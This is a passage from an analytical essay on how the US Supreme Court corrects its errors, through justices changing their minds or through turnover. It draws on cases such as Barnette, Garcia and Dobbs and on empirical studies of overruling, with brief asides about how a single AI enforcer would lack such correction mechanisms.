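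| *Plessy* (1896), rejected for schools in *Brown* (1954) | All the original judges had gone by 1921, with no effect for decades; Warren's arrival secured a majority | Up to four justices between 1952 and 1954, though Reed perhaps changed only his vote | The NAACP's suits and two administrations' support; federal enforcement afterwards | 58 |
| *Lochner* (1905), ended by *West Coast Hotel* (1937) | None in the last ten months; earlier appointments first revived the doctrine and later made a majority against it possible; Roosevelt's made the change last | Roberts, though he denied it | The Depression and perhaps the 1936 election, but not the court-packing plan | 32 (14 from *Adkins*) |

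These cases are famous partly because the rulings were abandoned, so they cannot show how often courts correct their mistakes. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the Supreme Court had overruled 228 of its own decisions by 2005. *Dred Scott* is not properly one of them, and the other two are not typical. Bad rulings that survive get less attention. In the *Insular Cases*, which began in 1901, several of the justices who had decided *Plessy* helped establish that people in Puerto Rico and other new territories did not have the full protection of the Constitution. Those decisions were still in force in 2022, when Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court to overrule them.

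The cases also cannot show that new judges tend to improve the law, since new judges also decided *Adkins*. The table's columns are hard to separate because presidents who win elections appoint judges, so political pressure and new judges tend to arrive together. Roosevelt's victory in 1936 may have influenced Roberts, and it certainly allowed Roosevelt to appoint the justices who soon outnumbered Roberts.

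None of these histories includes a court whose membership never changed. The closest case is the Supreme Court between Cardozo's arrival in 1932 and Van Devanter's replacement in 1937, when the same nine justices served for about five and a half years. During that time the Court came into open conflict with the elected government, and only one or two of the justices seem to have changed their positions.

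## Judges who changed their minds and judges who were replaced

Justice Roberts denied that he had changed his mind in 1937, which makes his vote weak evidence that judges can be persuaded. In 1942, three of his colleagues said in a published dissent that they had changed their minds about an earlier ruling on schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag. The Court overruled that decision in 1943, and we can count from the votes how many justices had changed their minds and how many were new to the Court.

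### Gobitis and Barnette, vote by vote

Lillian and William Gobitas were Jehovah's Witnesses in Minersville, Pennsylvania. Their school expelled them for refusing to salute the flag, because their church read the biblical ban on worshipping images as covering it. A trial judge and a unanimous appeals court ruled for the family. In June 1940 the Supreme Court ruled for the school by eight votes to one, as Annenberg Classroom's *Flag Salute Cases* notes. The decision was reported as *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*, a misspelling of the family's name. Harlan Stone dissented, and Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the country's security rested on national unity and that judges should leave the means of promoting it to legislatures and school boards.

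The eight votes were a case of correlated error, since at least three of the justices relied on Frankfurter's judgment. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Flag Salute Cases*, only Frankfurter and Chief Justice Hughes spoke about the case when the justices met to discuss it. France was falling to the German army at the time. Frankfurter, who had come from Austria at the age of 12 and had taught constitutional law at Harvard, spoke movingly about love of country. Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy, all recent appointees, were uneasy but went along with him. Black later said that "Felix mesmerized us", and Douglas said that the others were inclined to take Frankfurter "at face value". Murphy drafted a dissent and then dropped it. Stone circulated his own dissent only after the three had agreed to join Frankfurter, and none of them wanted to back out.

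The decision set off mob attacks on Witnesses in towns from Maine to Texas. One sheriff who did not intervene explained, "They're traitors—the Supreme Court says so." Law reviews and much of the press condemned the ruling. When Douglas told Frankfurter after the summer that Black was having second thoughts, Frankfurter asked whether Black had been rereading the Constitution. "No," Douglas replied, "he has been reading the papers." Stone later denied that the reaction outside the Court had influenced the justices.

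In June 1942 the Court upheld licence taxes on Witnesses who sold religious literature, in *Jones v. Opelika*. Black, Douglas and Murphy dissented along with Stone, and added that they now thought *Gobitis* "was wrongly decided". By then the West Virginia Board of Education had made the salute compulsory in a resolution that borrowed heavily from Frankfurter's opinion. Some Witnesses sued in federal court. Judge John Parker noted that four of the seven *Gobitis* justices still on the Court had now rejected the decision, so he and his colleagues declined to follow it, which was unusual for a lower court.

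The Supreme Court agreed with them in June 1943, by six votes to three. Two members of the *Gobitis* majority, Hughes and James McReynolds, had left in 1941. Stone had replaced Hughes as chief justice, and Robert Jackson had taken Stone's old seat. McReynolds's seat had gone briefly to James Byrnes and then, in January 1943, to Wiley Rutledge.

| Justices | Vote in *Gobitis* (1940) | Vote in *Barnette* (1943) |
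|---|---|---|
| Stone | Against the compulsory salute | Against |
| Black, Douglas, Murphy | For | Against |
| Frankfurter, Roberts, Reed | For | For |
| Hughes, McReynolds | For | Had left the Court |
| Jackson, Rutledge | Not yet on the Court | Against |

Stone and the three converts would have lost by four votes to five if nobody had left the Court, assuming that Hughes and McReynolds stuck to their views. Without the converts, Stone and the two newcomers would have lost by three to six. Neither group could therefore have overruled *Gobitis* without the other. They were not quite equally necessary, because one newcomer would have been enough with all three converts, while both newcomers together still needed at least two converts.

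The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) show that the two groups also had different reasons. Jackson, a newcomer who wrote for the majority, had little sympathy for the Witnesses. The earlier Court had assumed that a state may require schoolchildren to salute the flag, and had considered only whether religious objectors should be exempt. Jackson thought the question was whether officials may compel anyone to profess a belief, and he answered that they may not.

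Black and Douglas joined that opinion but gave narrower grounds for changing their votes. They had joined *Gobitis* because they did not want to make the Constitution "a rigid bar" against state regulation. "Long reflection" had convinced them that this principle was sound but that they had applied it wrongly. Their reluctance was a reaction to the Court's conduct before 1937, so they had arguably taken the lesson of *Lochner* too far. Roberts and Stanley Reed said in one sentence that they still adhered to *Gobitis*. Frankfurter dissented at length and with some bitterness.

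It is not clear that any justice was argued out of a firm conviction. The one justice known to have been sure of himself in 1940 did not change his mind. The three who did had doubted the ruling from the start, and Murphy had even drafted part of a dissent. Over the next three years they gained some distance from Frankfurter and from the fall of France, and they saw what followed the ruling.

The Court reversed its decision in *Jones v. Opelika* because one justice was replaced. It first ruled against the Witnesses five to four, then reheard the case after Rutledge took Byrnes's place and ruled for them five to four in May 1943, eleven months after the first decision. Every justice who sat both times, including Jackson, voted as before.

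### Blackmun changes sides

In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), by contrast, the law changed only because one justice changed his mind. The question was whether Congress could make state and local governments pay their workers the federal minimum wage and overtime. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court had held that it could, for schools and hospitals. In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), the Court overruled that decision by five votes to four and held that Congress could not interfere in "areas of traditional governmental functions" such as police and fire protection.

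The 1976 reversal came from turnover. The majority consisted of Potter Stewart, who had dissented the first time, and four justices whom President Nixon had appointed since 1968. But Harry Blackmun, one of the four, joined hesitantly. In a one-paragraph concurrence, he wrote that he was "not untroubled" by what the ruling might imply, and that he might be misreading it.

For several years, the Court failed to use its new rule. Louk (2016), in *Repairing the Irreparable*, reconstructed what happened from the justices' private papers. Between 1981 and 1983 the Court heard a series of challenges to federal laws and struck down none of them under the 1976 test. Blackmun later observed in the Court's opinion in *Garcia* that lower courts had protected licensing drivers but not regulating traffic, and running a highway authority but not running a mental health facility.

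In March 1984 the justices discussed whether San Antonio's bus system had to pay overtime. Blackmun said he could go either way, but provided the fifth vote to exempt it. Chief Justice Warren Burger assigned him the opinion. Blackmun believed Burger habitually gave opinions to the least persuaded member of the majority. Blackmun's law clerk, Scott McIntosh, looked for a workable definition of a traditional function and concluded that there wasn't one. He pointed out that the Court had tried a similar distinction in tax cases and dropped it as unworkable in 1946. He also argued that a state's citizens, not federal judges, should decide what their government does. In a memorandum of 8 May, he urged Blackmun to change his vote.

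On 11 June Blackmun told his colleagues that he could "find no principled way in which to affirm" and sent them a draft that reached the opposite result. Justice Lewis Powell wrote on his copy, "Wow! Case should have been reassigned." The draft criticised the 1976 decision, *National League of Cities*, but did not overrule it. The Court then asked the lawyers to argue whether it should be overruled, and in February 1985 overruled it by five votes to four.

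The only new justice since 1976 was Sandra Day O'Connor, who replaced Stewart in 1981. She voted in *Garcia* as he had voted in 1976, so her arrival did not change the count. Karst, in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority 469 U.S. 528 (1985)*, credits the reversal to Blackmun's change of vote. It is among the clearest examples of correction without replacement in the Court's history. But McIntosh, the clerk who prompted the change, was new and had played no part in the 1976 decision. Law clerks usually serve for a year, so a justice with life tenure still hears from someone new every term.

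Blackmun also changed his mind under favourable conditions. He had never been confident, he could look back on eight years of failed attempts to apply the rule, and he had to write the opinion himself. Writing it seems to have mattered a good deal, because the reasons that had seemed adequate when he voted turned out to be inadequate when he wrote them down.

It is unclear whether *Garcia* corrected an error. William Rehnquist predicted in dissent that the principle behind the 1976 decision would "in time command a majority" again, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* treats the prediction as soon fulfilled. The prediction held more for the general concern for state sovereignty than for the 1976 test. According to Louk, later Courts protected the states through narrower rules that are easier to apply, such as a ban on Congress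 giving orders to state officials. So Blackmun's practical objection has held up better than his view that states could protect themselves through the political process.

### Overrulings within one generation of judges

A few well-known switches cannot show how often judges change their minds. A better sample would be all the overrulings in which some of the original judges were still sitting, because each of those judges had a chance to admit a mistake. Powe assembled roughly this sample in *Intragenerational constitutional overruling*. He looked for cases in which the Supreme Court formally overruled one of its own significant constitutional precedents within the same judicial generation, and included only precedents decided after Roosevelt announced his court-packing plan. He found some three dozen, about one every other term. In every case at least one justice, and usually more than one,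 had taken part in both decisions.

One limit of the design is that deciding which precedents are significant takes judgment. A more serious limit is that the sample contains only successful overrulings, so it leaves out every time the original judges reconsidered a precedent and kept it. If judges who refuse to change their minds usually save their precedents, a study of overruled precedents will make judges look more flexible than they are.

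The sample shows that a court can overrule itself without waiting for a whole generation to die, but it doesn't show that the original judges did the overruling. In an older example, the *Legal Tender Cases* of 1871, the Court reversed its 1870 decision that Congress could not make people accept paper money for debts contracted before the money was issued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yes, The Supreme Court Has Reversed A Precedent* describes how the reversal followed the appointment of two justices who favoured paper money. None of the justices who sat in both cases changed sides.

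Something similar happened in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), which allowed juries in capital cases to hear about a murder's effect on the victim's family. It overruled two decisions that were two and four years old. Two members of the earlier majority had left by then, and all three who remained dissented, including Thurgood Marshall, who retired the next day. Kiel's *Good for This Day and This Day Only* quotes Marshall's dissent, which said that "power, not reason, is the new currency of this Court's decisionmaking". Antonin Scalia, who was in the *Payne* majority, had made much the same observation two years earlier without complaint, writing, by Powe's account, that overrulings "rarely occur without changes in the Court's personnel". The two judges agreed on so little that they are probably right about this pattern, though neither had counted the cases.

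When the Supreme Court kept the core of *Roe v. Wade* in a 1992 abortion case, three of its nine justices had sat in *Roe* nineteen years earlier, and all three held to their views. Blackmun, who had written *Roe*, still supported it in full, and the two original dissenters, Rehnquist and Byron White, still wanted to overrule it. The justices who moved were O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, who had not sat in *Roe*. As Powe describes them, they appear to have changed their positions at least partly out of respect for precedent. Judges can therefore change their minds in favour of keeping an old ruling, which delays correction if the ruling is a bad one.

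### What new colleagues do to the judges who stay

Besides adding a vote, a new judge might persuade the judges who are already there. If so, replacing a few judges would correct many mistakes. O'Connor persuaded a colleague in her first year, in a 1982 case about federal energy law. Burger had voted with the majority and assigned the opinion to Blackmun. After O'Connor circulated a dissent, Burger told his colleagues that she had persuaded him and, as Louk found in the papers, switched his vote. Powell largely agreed with her too, but Blackmun kept his majority by one vote.

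Meinke and Scott (2007), in *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change*, tested whether this happens regularly. They studied two questions that the Supreme Court faces repeatedly: whether a police search was lawful and whether a confession was admissible under *Miranda*. For each justice, they recorded whether the vote switched between the defendant's side and the prosecution's from one case to the next. The search data covered 183 cases from 1963 to 2003, excluding 19 that involved more than one search. The confession data covered *Miranda* and 63 later cases. Because the cases differed, they adjusted for facts such as whether the police had searched a house or a car and whether they had a warrant.

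They then compared ordinary terms with the nine that were the first after an appointment that moved the Court's median, the position of the justice in the middle. In search cases, the estimated chance that a justice who had last voted for the defendant would switch to the prosecution was 41% in ordinary terms and 56% in those nine. The chance of a switch in the other direction rose from 27% to 37%. In confession cases, the chance of a switch towards the prosecution rose from 46% to 66%, but there was no statistically significant change in the chance of a switch towards the defendant.

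These effects are large, but they do not measure changes of mind. Even in ordinary terms, the estimated chance of a switch was between a quarter and a half, mostly because searches differ in ways that no adjustment fully captures. The estimates also apply to a justice with only a short run of consistent votes, and a switch became less likely the longer a justice had voted the same way. Nine terms is also a small sample, because all the justices in a term experience the same appointment and the same national politics.

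The bigger problem is that Meinke and Scott's measure does not show whether any justice moved towards the newcomer. They treated liberal and conservative appointments alike, and found that justices became less predictable in both directions. They also say they cannot separate persuasion from bargaining. A justice may vote differently after an appointment because a colleague made a good argument, or because there is now a majority worth joining.

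Their opening example illustrates the second possibility, since Justice Tom Clark changed his vote on a precedent but apparently never changed his opinion of it. He disagreed with a 1949 decision that let state courts use evidence from illegal searches. In 1954 he followed it anyway, "with great reluctance", and wrote that strict adherence might "produce needed converts for its extinction". In 1961, with new colleagues on the Court, he wrote the opinion that overruled it.

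*Drift, Draft, or Drag* (Smirnov and Smith, 2011) examined which way sitting justices moved after 26 changes of membership between 1937 and 2004, using liberal-to-conservative scores much like Ho and Quinn's. The justices shifted away from newcomers more often than towards them, the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers persuaded their colleagues. When an appointment moved the Court to the right, the other justices tended to move somewhat to the left, and vice versa, particularly in 1938–1948 and 1975–1995. In the 1950s and 1960s they moved little in either direction in response to appointments.

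Smirnov and Smith suggest that justices do this to protect the Court's standing, which sudden changes of course would damage. That would fit the 1992 abortion decision, but the scores cannot show motives. The scores are also relative, so a newcomer at one end of the line may make colleagues appear to have moved when they have not. With those cautions, the two studies give little support to the idea that new judges routinely change the minds of sitting ones. O'Connor's success with Burger seems to be an exception. A new judge probably affects a court mainly through one vote, and the other judges may partly offset it.

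### Scientists who died and adults who were asked again

Evidence on replacement is better outside the courts, where there are far more people to study. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, and seldom because they are convinced. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this. They took 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research, and compared the small fields those scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive. Since the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, a difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the death.

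After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. Many of these other scientists were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars could block rivals directly when they died, for example by editing a journal or sitting on a grants committee. Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they did not want to challenge the leading figure, or expected to get nowhere if they did. They also entered less often where the star's former collaborators still controlled journals and funding.

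This applies only partly to judges. Frankfurter's effect on his colleagues in 1940 was much like a star scientist's effect on a field, in that their admiration for his expertise discouraged disagreement without his having to forbid it. But Black, Douglas and Murphy broke with him within two years, while he was still on the Court, so deference can end without a death. The comparison is also limited because anyone may write a paper in a dead scientist's field, whereas a dead judge leaves one seat, which a president chooses someone to fill. Azoulay and colleagues measured what people published and cited, but not whether scientists already in the field changed their beliefs, so their results do not show that Planck was right about stubbornness. Nor do citations show that the new work was closer to the truth.

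Kiley and Vaisey (2020) addressed stubbornness more directly in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asked the same adults the same questions three times, two years apart. They tested whether a person's second answer predicted the third better than the first answer did. It should if people update their views, because it is more recent. If people have settled views and their answers only vary around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

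Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the results were mixed but fitted settled views better. Most changes between one interview and the next did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults and on prominent public issues. This evidence suggests that when a society changes its opinion, a good part of the change comes from young people with different views replacing their elders. But the study followed each person for only four years, so it could easily miss views that shift over twenty years.

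Judges are older than most adults, so their views should be even more settled. The four justices who stood by *Adkins* for fourteen years and the three whose views on *Roe* had not changed in nineteen fit this well. But judges deal with prominent issues, on which Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change. Unlike survey respondents, they also hear a paid advocate make the best case against their own view, and they have to publish reasons that colleagues will attack. A memorandum and a failed draft changed Blackmun's mind when he was 75.

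Studies of judges' votes over whole careers suggest more change than the survey results do. Meinke and Scott cite research by Epstein, Hoekstra and colleagues, who found that many US justices changed over time even after allowing for changes in the cases, some becoming more liberal and others more conservative. A similar study of Canada's Supreme Court found only two justices whose voting changed significantly. But a judge who has grown more conservative over twenty years may be abandoning errors or acquiring them, so a change in voting is not necessarily a correction.

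Even if few judges change their minds, those who do can matter on a closely divided court of nine. Blackmun's change of mind was enough to tip the court, and the three judges who changed their minds in 1943 needed only one more vote, which an ordinary retirement supplied. A single AI enforcer would have no closely divided colleagues and no vacancies to fill, so correction from within would depend entirely on whether it could revise its own values.

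## Statistics on overruling and the dispute over whether it corrects anything

Researchers have counted how often courts overrule their own decisions and examined what usually leads them to do so, mostly for the US Supreme Court. Overruling is rare, and it becomes more likely when justices with different views join the Court. Counting alone cannot show whether the new rulings are better than the old ones.

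### How often the Supreme Court overrules itself

According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (April 2026), 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through the term that began in October 2024, or about 0.8%, overturned an earlier one. The rate was 0.3% or less in every period before 1925, peaked at 2.1% between 1965 and 1984, and was 1.4% between 2005 and 2024.

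One case can overturn several precedents at once. Pew's breakdown by age adds up to 292 overturned decisions, about 1% of all the Court has decided. On average, these decisions had stood for about 29 years, longer than the two decades or so that a justice serves. Those overturned in the latest twenty terms had stood for about 38 years on average. More than half of the 292 were overturned within 25 years, including 71 within a decade, while ten lasted a century or more.

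The 29-year average covers only rulings the Court has overruled and leaves out mistaken ones still in force, so it does not measure how long the Court takes to correct a mistake. If the Court overruled the *Insular Cases* tomorrow, after more than 120 years, the average would rise, and the Court would look slower at correcting mistakes even though it had just corrected one. The increase from 29 to 38 years is also hard to interpret, because the early Court had no old precedents to overturn. The first decision it overturned, in 1810, was two years old.

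Criminal procedure accounts for 27% of the cases that overturned a precedent but only 11% of all the Court's cases. Federal tax cases are about half as common among the overturning cases as among all its cases. This fits Brandeis's view that constitutional precedents should be easier to overrule, since criminal procedure is largely constitutional law and tax law is largely statutory. But the two subjects differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

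### Overrulings that the counts miss

Pew relies on a list kept by the Library of Congress, which includes a case only if the majority said it was overturning a precedent or used equivalent language. The list therefore omits precedents overridden by statute or constitutional amendment, such as *Dred Scott*. It also omits errors that nobody has persuaded the Court to reconsider. The Court now hears fewer than a hundred cases a year out of thousands of petitions, and it can leave a bad precedent in place by declining to hear a challenge.

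The list also omits precedents that the Court has greatly weakened without formally overruling. In 2025 Chief Justice John Roberts (not the Owen Roberts of 1937) defended his colleagues by pointing out that they had overruled fewer than two precedents a year, well below the rate of earlier modern Courts. Fritze, in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*, accepts the numbers but describes rulings that have much the same effect without using the word "overruled".

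His main example is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that voters who challenge an electoral map as racially discriminatory must give strong grounds for inferring that lawmakers intended to disadvantage minority voters. It had largely rejected that argument three years earlier in a case from Alabama. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Alabama decision still stood, because the Court had addressed only the arguments the parties made in that case. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had overturned the Court's precedents on the subject. Because the majority denied this, a count of explicit overrulings would probably leave the case out.

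Lee Epstein, a political scientist, has tried to measure these lesser departures. In 558 cases where lawyers attacked a precedent, the Court explicitly overturned it in 4% and departed from it in about 28%, according to figures Fritze quotes. That is perhaps six or seven lesser departures for every explicit overruling.

*The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* (Epstein, Landes and Liptak, 2015), the source of these percentages, covers the 2005 to 2013 terms, before any of President Trump's appointees joined the Court. It began with 628 argued cases, and lawyers asked for a departure in fewer than half of them, so 558 cannot be the number of cases. It may be the number of precedents under attack, since lawyers often attack several in one case. Whatever 558 counts, the gap between 4% and 28% is large enough to show that counts of explicit overrulings miss most of what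 courts do to precedents they dislike.

### What makes a precedent vulnerable

Most early studies of why precedents are overruled looked only at overruled precedents. Spriggs and Hansford (2001), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, also included precedents that were not overruled. They examined 5,971 cases that the Court decided after oral argument in its 1946 to 1995 terms. The Court overruled 97 of them within the same period.

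They used duration analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Each precedent contributes one observation for every year after the decision, until the Court overrules it or the study ends. For each year, the analysis estimates the hazard, which is the risk that the Court will overrule a precedent it has not already overruled. A precedent still standing in 1995 counts only as having lasted until then, because the Court might overrule it later.

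Spriggs and Hansford measured ideology by giving each justice a score in each of twelve areas of law, equal to the percentage of liberal votes the justice cast in that area over a whole career. They gave each precedent the median score of the justices in its majority. The ideological distance in each later year was the gap between that score and the median score of the justices then on the Court. If the median justice in the old majority voted for the liberal side in 70% of criminal cases, and the median justice on the later Court did so in 40%, the distance would be 30 points. The largest distance in the data was about 56 points.

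Each point of distance raised the yearly risk by 4.4%. The increases compound, so a distance of 30 points multiplies the risk by about 3.6. Other features of a precedent mattered too:

| Feature of the precedent | Change in the yearly risk that the Court overrules it |
|---|---|
| Ten more points of ideological distance | 54% higher |
| It interpreted a statute, not the Constitution | 48% lower |
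| Each time a later majority distinguished, limited, questioned or criticised it | 57% higher |
| The original vote was as close as possible | 54% higher |
| The original vote was unanimous | 47% lower |
| Each concurring opinion, in which a justice agreed but wrote separately | 22% higher |

How often later majorities had followed a precedent made no clear difference to whether the Court overruled it. Neither did the views of Congress and the president, which is a little surprising given the events of 1937. Outside pressure may matter mainly in rare crises, and the years after 1946 had nothing quite like the fight over the New Deal.

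All these percentages apply to a very small base. An average precedent from the 1940s had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being overruled in its twenty-fifth year, and a 97% chance of lasting at least fifty years. Two hypothetical constitutional precedents, each decided by a single vote, show what can change these odds. If the Court drifts steadily away from the first ideologically until the distance reaches its maximum, that precedent still has a 78% chance of surviving fifty years. If the Court stays ideologically close to the second but treats it negatively once every five years, its chance is only 20%.

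Spriggs and Hansford probably overstate the influence of legal norms when they conclude that norms affect overruling more than the justices' policy preferences do. The justices themselves choose to treat a precedent negatively, and they may do so to prepare for overruling it. John Roberts wrote the 2010 and 2020 opinions that refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor*. The ABA Journal reports that he called the precedent a "dried husk" at oral argument in *Slaughter*. He then wrote the opinion overruling it, which cited both refusals. It would be odd to say that a legal norm about weakened precedents had constrained him.

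Spriggs and Hansford anticipated this objection. Among overruled precedents, the average negative treatment came about 60% of the way from the decision to its overruling, rather than shortly before the overruling. Leaving negative treatments out of the analysis also barely changed the estimated effect of ideology. These are reasonable answers, but a patient majority could start weakening a precedent long before it has the votes to overrule.

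The study also cannot detect changes of mind, because it gives each justice the same scores for a whole career. The Court's measured position moves only when its membership changes. Harry Blackmun has one fixed position on federal power in these data, although his change of mind reversed the law in 1985. The 4.4% is therefore an estimate of what happens when justices with different records replace one another, and it does not measure the effect of persuasion.

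Epstein and colleagues object that the study treats every precedent as at risk every year, although the Court rarely overrules one unless someone asks it to. They looked only at cases in which a lawyer or an outside group had asked for a departure. In those cases, it made little difference whether the precedent interpreted the Constitution. Criticism of the precedent by lower courts and lawyers was a better predictor of a departure. So it is unclear whether the Court has followed Brandeis's rule since 2005, although almost every justice in that period endorsed it in at least one opinion.

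Split votes, separate opinions and complaints from lower courts tended to come before a correction, or at least a change. They show later judges where a precedent is weak. A single enforcer would produce none of these signals unless its designers arranged for them, so anyone reviewing its rulings would have to find the weak ones another way.

### Whether ideology also drives narrowing

If justices narrow precedents for ideological reasons, then some of the effect that Spriggs and Hansford attributed to legal norms was due to ideology. Cape and Kastellec (2026) provide evidence on this in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, although they were mainly studying who controls the content of an opinion: the justice in the middle of the whole Court, the justice in the middle of the majority, or the justice who writes it.

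They tried to infer whose views an opinion reflected from how later Courts treated it. In 1990, for example, the Court upheld limits on corporate spending in elections. Thurgood Marshall, one of the most liberal justices, wrote the opinion, but the six-member majority included the conservative William Rehnquist. If the opinion reflected Marshall's views, it was very far from the more conservative Court that overruled it in 2010, in *Citizens United*. If it reflected the views of the justice in the middle, the distance was much smaller. Across thousands of precedents, the right theory should be the one whose distances best predict which precedents later Courts treat badly.

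Cape and Kastellec collected 10,867 instances between 1953 and 2023 of the Court treating one of its precedents positively or negatively. It followed the precedent 5,254 times, distinguished it 4,908 times and overruled it 190 times, and the rest fell in between. The later Court's ideological distance from the opinion's author predicted negative treatment poorly, while its distance from the median of the original Court or of the original majority predicted it better. The model predicted that 47% of treatments would be negative when the later Court's median matched that of the original majority, and 66% when the two were furthest apart.

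Cape and Kastellec repeatedly fitted each model to part of the data and tested it on the rest to find out which theory predicted best. The best models measured the later Court by the average position of its conservative bloc rather than by its median justice. They take this as a sign that power lies with the middle of the majority, which on the present Court would be some way to the right of the median justice.

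So ideology influences narrowing, and the line between preferences and norms is less clear than Spriggs and Hansford's conclusion suggests. But even a Court with the same outlook as the original majority would treat a precedent negatively nearly half the time. Most distinguishing is probably ordinary legal work, in which a judge notices that the new case really is different. Distinguishing makes up almost nine-tenths of the negative treatments, so these results are only indirect evidence about overruling.

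### Marshall's objection in Payne

In his dissent in *Payne v. Tennessee*, the 1991 case on evidence about victims' families, Marshall blamed new justices for the overruling of two precedents. Spriggs and Hansford quote his remark that "It takes little detective work to discern just what has changed". He meant that Anthony Kennedy and David Souter had replaced Lewis Powell and William Brennan.

Rehnquist, by then chief justice, gave reasons that were more legal. He argued that precedent matters most for contracts and property, where people have made plans around it, and least for rules of evidence and procedure. He added that the two precedents had passed by the narrowest of margins, over spirited dissents. Narrow decisions are in fact overruled more often, but a narrow margin is less convincing as a justification for overruling, because it invites each new majority to treat its predecessor's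 close decisions as provisional.

Marshall listed seventeen other precedents that he thought this reasoning endangered. Banks, in *Reversals of Precedent and Judicial Policy-Making*, checked them about six years later. The Court had overturned four in part and distinguished or limited four more, nearly half of the list. Banks also counted 28 overruling decisions since Rehnquist became chief justice in 1986. Twenty-two came in the seven terms up to 1993, about three a term, when four new justices joined and moved the Court to the right. The rate fell to one and a half a term over the next four terms, when two new justices joined without moving it further right.

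Banks thinks Marshall was only partly correct. The Court had clearly moved to the right, but its reasons for overruling were traditional, and in his view courts normally re-examine precedent when their membership changes quickly. Even if so, this does not really answer Marshall, who was objecting to the normal pattern as much as to one case.

Other evidence suggests that justices seldom let precedent override their own views. According to SCOTUSblog, the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth found that justices who dissent from an important decision overwhelmingly continue to dissent in later cases rather than accept it. It is therefore not surprising that they overrule the precedent once new colleagues give them a majority.

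Still, a decision to overrule can be right even when new justices supplied the votes for it. *Brown* also depended partly on a new justice, and almost nobody now wants *Plessy* back.

A deeper difficulty is that justices disagree about what counts as an error. Before she joined the Court, the law professor Amy Coney Barrett argued in *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement* that stare decisis sometimes has little to do with correcting mistakes and often serves to manage deep disagreements between justices about how to read the Constitution. A justice who reads it by its original public meaning and one who reads it by its evolving principles will each find errors that the other regards as sound law. When the balance between them shifts, one side can sincerely describe the resulting reversals as corrections and the other as damage.

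### Dobbs, Loper Bright and Slaughter

Barrett was one of the five justices who overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The Court upheld Mississippi's abortion law by six votes to three, but Chief Justice Roberts would have done so without overruling *Roe* altogether, so the vote to overrule was five to four.

Alito wrote for the majority that *Roe* was "egregiously wrong from the start". He argued that the Constitution does not mention abortion, and that the right had no deep roots in American history, since most states treated abortion as a crime when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. He concluded that the question belonged to voters and legislatures. He also compared *Roe* with *Plessy*, and argued that a court need not wait for new facts to overrule a decision that wrong.

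Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Kagan replied in a joint dissent that no change in law or fact had undermined *Roe* and that only the Court's membership had changed. They thought it perverse to define women's liberty by the laws of 1868, when women could not vote on those laws or on the Fourteenth Amendment. They also stressed that two generations of women had planned their lives around the right.

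Alito's point about *Plessy* is sound, as Harlan's dissent shows, but his argument depends entirely on whether *Roe* was wrong to a similar degree, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The dissenters' point about the Court's membership explains why the ruling came in 2022, but it cannot show that *Roe* was right.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Roberts wrote for the majority that interpreting statutes is a court's job, and that Congress had said so in a 1946 law. Kagan argued in dissent that Congress usually prefers to have experts fill the gaps in technical laws, and that it had left *Chevron* alone for forty years. By Brandeis's reasoning, *Chevron* should have been an especially safe precedent, since Congress could have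 changed the rule at any time with an ordinary statute.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Roberts based the decision on the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to the president. He argued that a president who cannot dismiss officials cannot be answerable for how they carry out the laws, and that voters will not know whom to blame. He added that the first Congress had accepted the president's power to dismiss officials in 1789, and that the Supreme Court had confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926). On this view, *Humphrey's Executor* was the departure from precedent, and the Court was returning to its older rule.

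Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She pointed out that *Humphrey's* was unanimous and had upheld the same statute now before the Court. The only removal power the Constitution spells out is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Congress had been creating commissions with this kind of protection since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws.

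Each side had to deal with an awkward fact. In 2020 Roberts and two other members of the *Slaughter* majority had suggested that Congress could repair a different agency, whose single director was unlawfully protected from removal, by putting a multimember commission in charge. That is hard to reconcile with the view that *Humphrey's* already had no force. The dissenters did not defend the 1935 Court's reason for its decision, that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, and neither did Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who brought the case.

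Neither *Chevron* nor *Humphrey's* began as a liberal precedent. *Chevron* upheld a Reagan administration environmental rule that industry had wanted. *Humphrey's*, written by one of the four conservatives, went against Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired a commissioner hostile to his programme. Both rulings were unanimous. By the time they fell, liberals and conservatives had switched sides on them, presumably because their views of who would benefit had changed. A score that places justices on a line from liberal to conservative cannot capture this switch. The switch also suggests that some of what the justices call legal principle follows political interest, on both sides.

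### Three possible tests of improvement

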